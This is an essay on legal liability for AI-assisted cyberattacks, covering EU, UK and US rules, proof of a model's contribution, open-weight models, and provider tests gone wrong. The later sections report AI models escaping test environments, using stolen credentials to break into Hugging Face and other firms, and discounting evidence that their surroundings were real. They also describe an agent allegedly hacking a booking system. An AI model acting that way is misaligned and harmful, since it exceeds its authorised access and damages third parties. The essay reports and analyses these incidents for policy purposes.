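The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including help with cyberattacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty and the Act's other rules for makers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble safety regulation more than liability. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to help victims sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

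Shelby (2026) explains in *The AI Resilience Gap* that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone the act's main rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. Shelby also distinguishes rules that make an AI system trustworthy from rules that keep a service running when something fails. A hospital that uses only well-tested AI could still have to close for two weeks if a criminal attacked it using a different AI system.

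British financial authorities have concentrated on keeping services running. In a joint statement on May 15, 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that leading models could already outperform a skilled hacker in some respects, at much lower cost. They told financial firms to find and repair flaws faster, including those in open-source software, to plan for old systems that no longer get updates, and to consider whether they had suitable insurance. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) notes that the statement added no new requirements.

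In finance, then, Britain leaves security to the firms that could be attacked. That is reasonable for a large bank, which has money, staff and a regulator watching it, but it offers little guidance on protecting a hospital. Britain can also designate outside suppliers as critical to the financial system and supervise them directly, and Shelby cites predictions that these will eventually include major AI companies. But this supervision is meant to stop a supplier's failure from disrupting banks, so an AI company could meet every requirement while a criminal used its model against a hospital.

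American victims have to rely mostly on older laws. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. The hospital would then have to prove that the provider was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring its model. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that American courts ask what practice would be reasonable, so a provider can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals are equally lax.

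Voluntary promises may therefore matter in court. On September 29, 2026, the White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies. If a company had promised a safeguard and then neglected it, the hospital's lawyers would want to tell the jury about the promise.

Members of Congress have proposed several changes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A discussion draft from March 2026 would instead require developers and businesses that use AI to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability. In September, Senate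 negotiators produced a draft that combines a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The hospital has no contract with the attacker's AI provider, so the most relevant proposal for it may be Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and, after taking control in January, may try to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm.

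### Proving what the model contributed

A right to sue is of little use to a victim who can't show that a model played any part in the attack. The victim can't tell from an exploit which model helped write it. The provider may have a record, but providers don't keep records forever. Anthropic, for example, keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. The conversation that produced the exploit might well be deleted by the time the attacker reached the hospital.

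Two bills could help with the evidence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the government's standards agency, NIST, to develop ways to identify AI agents and who is behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. They would help a company recognise an agent that follows the rules, but a criminal would leave out the identification. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes a second bill that would make AI companies report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights. That requirement would be more useful, provided the company learns of the incident while it still has the records.

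Even a complete record may not settle who caused the harm, because the provider could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a different model. For the first companies the criminal broke into, that argument depends on who else could have found the unknown flaw. The argument is stronger for the hospital, because the fix had been public for nine days and anyone with a good open-weight model could have studied it and written a new exploit. The AI-written code may therefore have made a large difference to the first break-in but very little to the one at the hospital.

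The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would use strict liability to remove part of the burden of proof. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill under which developers of the largest general-purpose models would pay for catastrophic harm their models caused, even if nobody could show negligence or a defect. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims could count harm from a single event or over 12 months, so many smaller attacks might together reach the threshold. Developers also couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to the businesses that build on their models.

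The best argument for this approach is that some danger remains however careful the company is. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when the crew follows every rule. American law makes the blasting company pay anyway. Under the model bill, victims would not have to examine an AI company's secret safety decisions, but they would still have to show that its AI model caused the harm, which is harder than telling whose dynamite exploded. The company is also least likely to pay in full in the worst cases, when the damage exceeds its assets.

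A single attack on a small hospital would probably fall below the threshold anyway, leaving negligence as the hospital's main route to compensation from an AI provider. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence as the law for developing and releasing such models. Negligence suits this case fairly well. A provider would owe nothing for missing one carefully disguised request but would have to pay for ignoring a police report about the attacker's account, so the hospital would at least have a specific failure to look for.

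### Open-weight models and providers out of reach

If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the only company to sue would be the one that published the model, which may have done so months earlier in another country. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by a model, or by altered versions of it, for five years after publishing the weights.

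Such a rule might persuade a company with large American assets to keep a model with strong hacking skills private for longer. A volunteer group or a company without American assets would have less to fear, so attackers could use its models instead. Small defenders would have fewer free models from companies that take the law seriously. Five years is also a long time to be liable for a model that newer ones may surpass within months.

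Liability is also harder to assign when someone has altered the model. Criminals often begin by removing a model's safety training, and product law has traditionally been more lenient toward manufacturers when someone else substantially changed their product. In a separate model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) defines a "substantial alteration" partly as a change by an outsider that materially affects what a model can do. If removing the safety training ended the developer's responsibility, the developer would have a defence in nearly every case involving a serious attacker. But holding the developer liable regardless would make it pay for changes it couldn't prevent. It seems fairer to ask whether the developer should have foreseen the change, and any developer that publishes a model's weights can foresee that someone might remove its safety training.

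The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name somebody in the United States who could receive legal papers, or lose the right to deploy their systems there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That would give the hospital someone to sue if the company kept selling to Americans. An injunction could stop an official service, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

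The companies that rent out computers to run open-weight models are easier to reach, though none of those hosting GLM-5.3 blocked Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. A host that ignores a credible report about a customer could reasonably be held liable for the harm that customer then causes, as the EU plans for platforms that leave fraudulent posts online. Making hosts pay for every attack would go too far, since they know even less about a customer's intentions than a model's developer would. Neither rule would cover an attacker who owns the hardware, so the hospital would have to rely on its own defences.

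### When the provider's own model breaks in

Liability is much simpler for attacks in which nobody asked a model to harm anyone, a kind that several companies disclosed in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and were seeking information they needed for their task, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

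The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed data. The system moved through the company's internal network, carrying out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the system out by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

*Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) describes similar accidents at other AI companies. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Meta and Anthropic also disclosed break-ins. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic later concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

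In these cases the provider ran the attacking system. It chose the task, set the safeguards and could keep a full record of what the model did, so a victim who learns whose model it was doesn't have to guess what the model contributed. The provider could also have prevented the attack by sealing the test environment properly, which costs far less than hardening every company on the internet and doesn't push determined criminals to other tools. The provider is therefore almost certainly the least-cost avoider. Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers don't need to be met, because liability here doesn't require the provider to stop someone else's crime.

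Negligence would probably be enough to make the provider pay in the known cases. In Tucker's report, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares such negligence to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked. The law has traditionally held tiger keepers strictly liable, so they pay even if the lock was good. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* notes that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to face the same strict liability. The argument works better for tests than for public releases, because the company gets most of the benefit of a test, decides how many to run and can compare that benefit with the likely damage.

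Strict liability might discourage some useful safety tests, because measuring a model's hacking skills means letting it hack something. But a company could still run most of those tests on computers with no outside connection. Secrecy is a more serious concern. Hugging Face initially didn't know which model had attacked it, and a company facing a large bill would have less reason to admit that its model was responsible. Strict liability would therefore have to come with requirements to report incidents and preserve records.

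Criminal punishment is harder to justify under current American law. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September that the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the main federal hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't look to that law, as it stands, for a charge.

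The defence may weaken with repetition. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it hadn't known its models might do this. But knowing that an accident is possible isn't the same as intending it, so this argument supports a negligence claim better than a hacking charge. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

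Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has acknowledged that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build, and opposed exempting them. But private lawsuits may not be enough, because victims that work with AI companies may often be reluctant to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he didn't want to sue OpenAI, although he thought companies should answer for their mistakes, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general, who can act whether or not Hugging Face sues, have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the incident.

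Harms caused by agents in ordinary use fall between these accidents and the attack on the hospital. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The man's request was innocent, so the company that supplied the agent was probably in the best position to prevent the hack. If he had asked the agent to break in, he would deserve much more of the blame. If he had built the agent himself from an open-weight model, the fitness studio might have nobody to pursue but him, even though he only asked for a place in the class.
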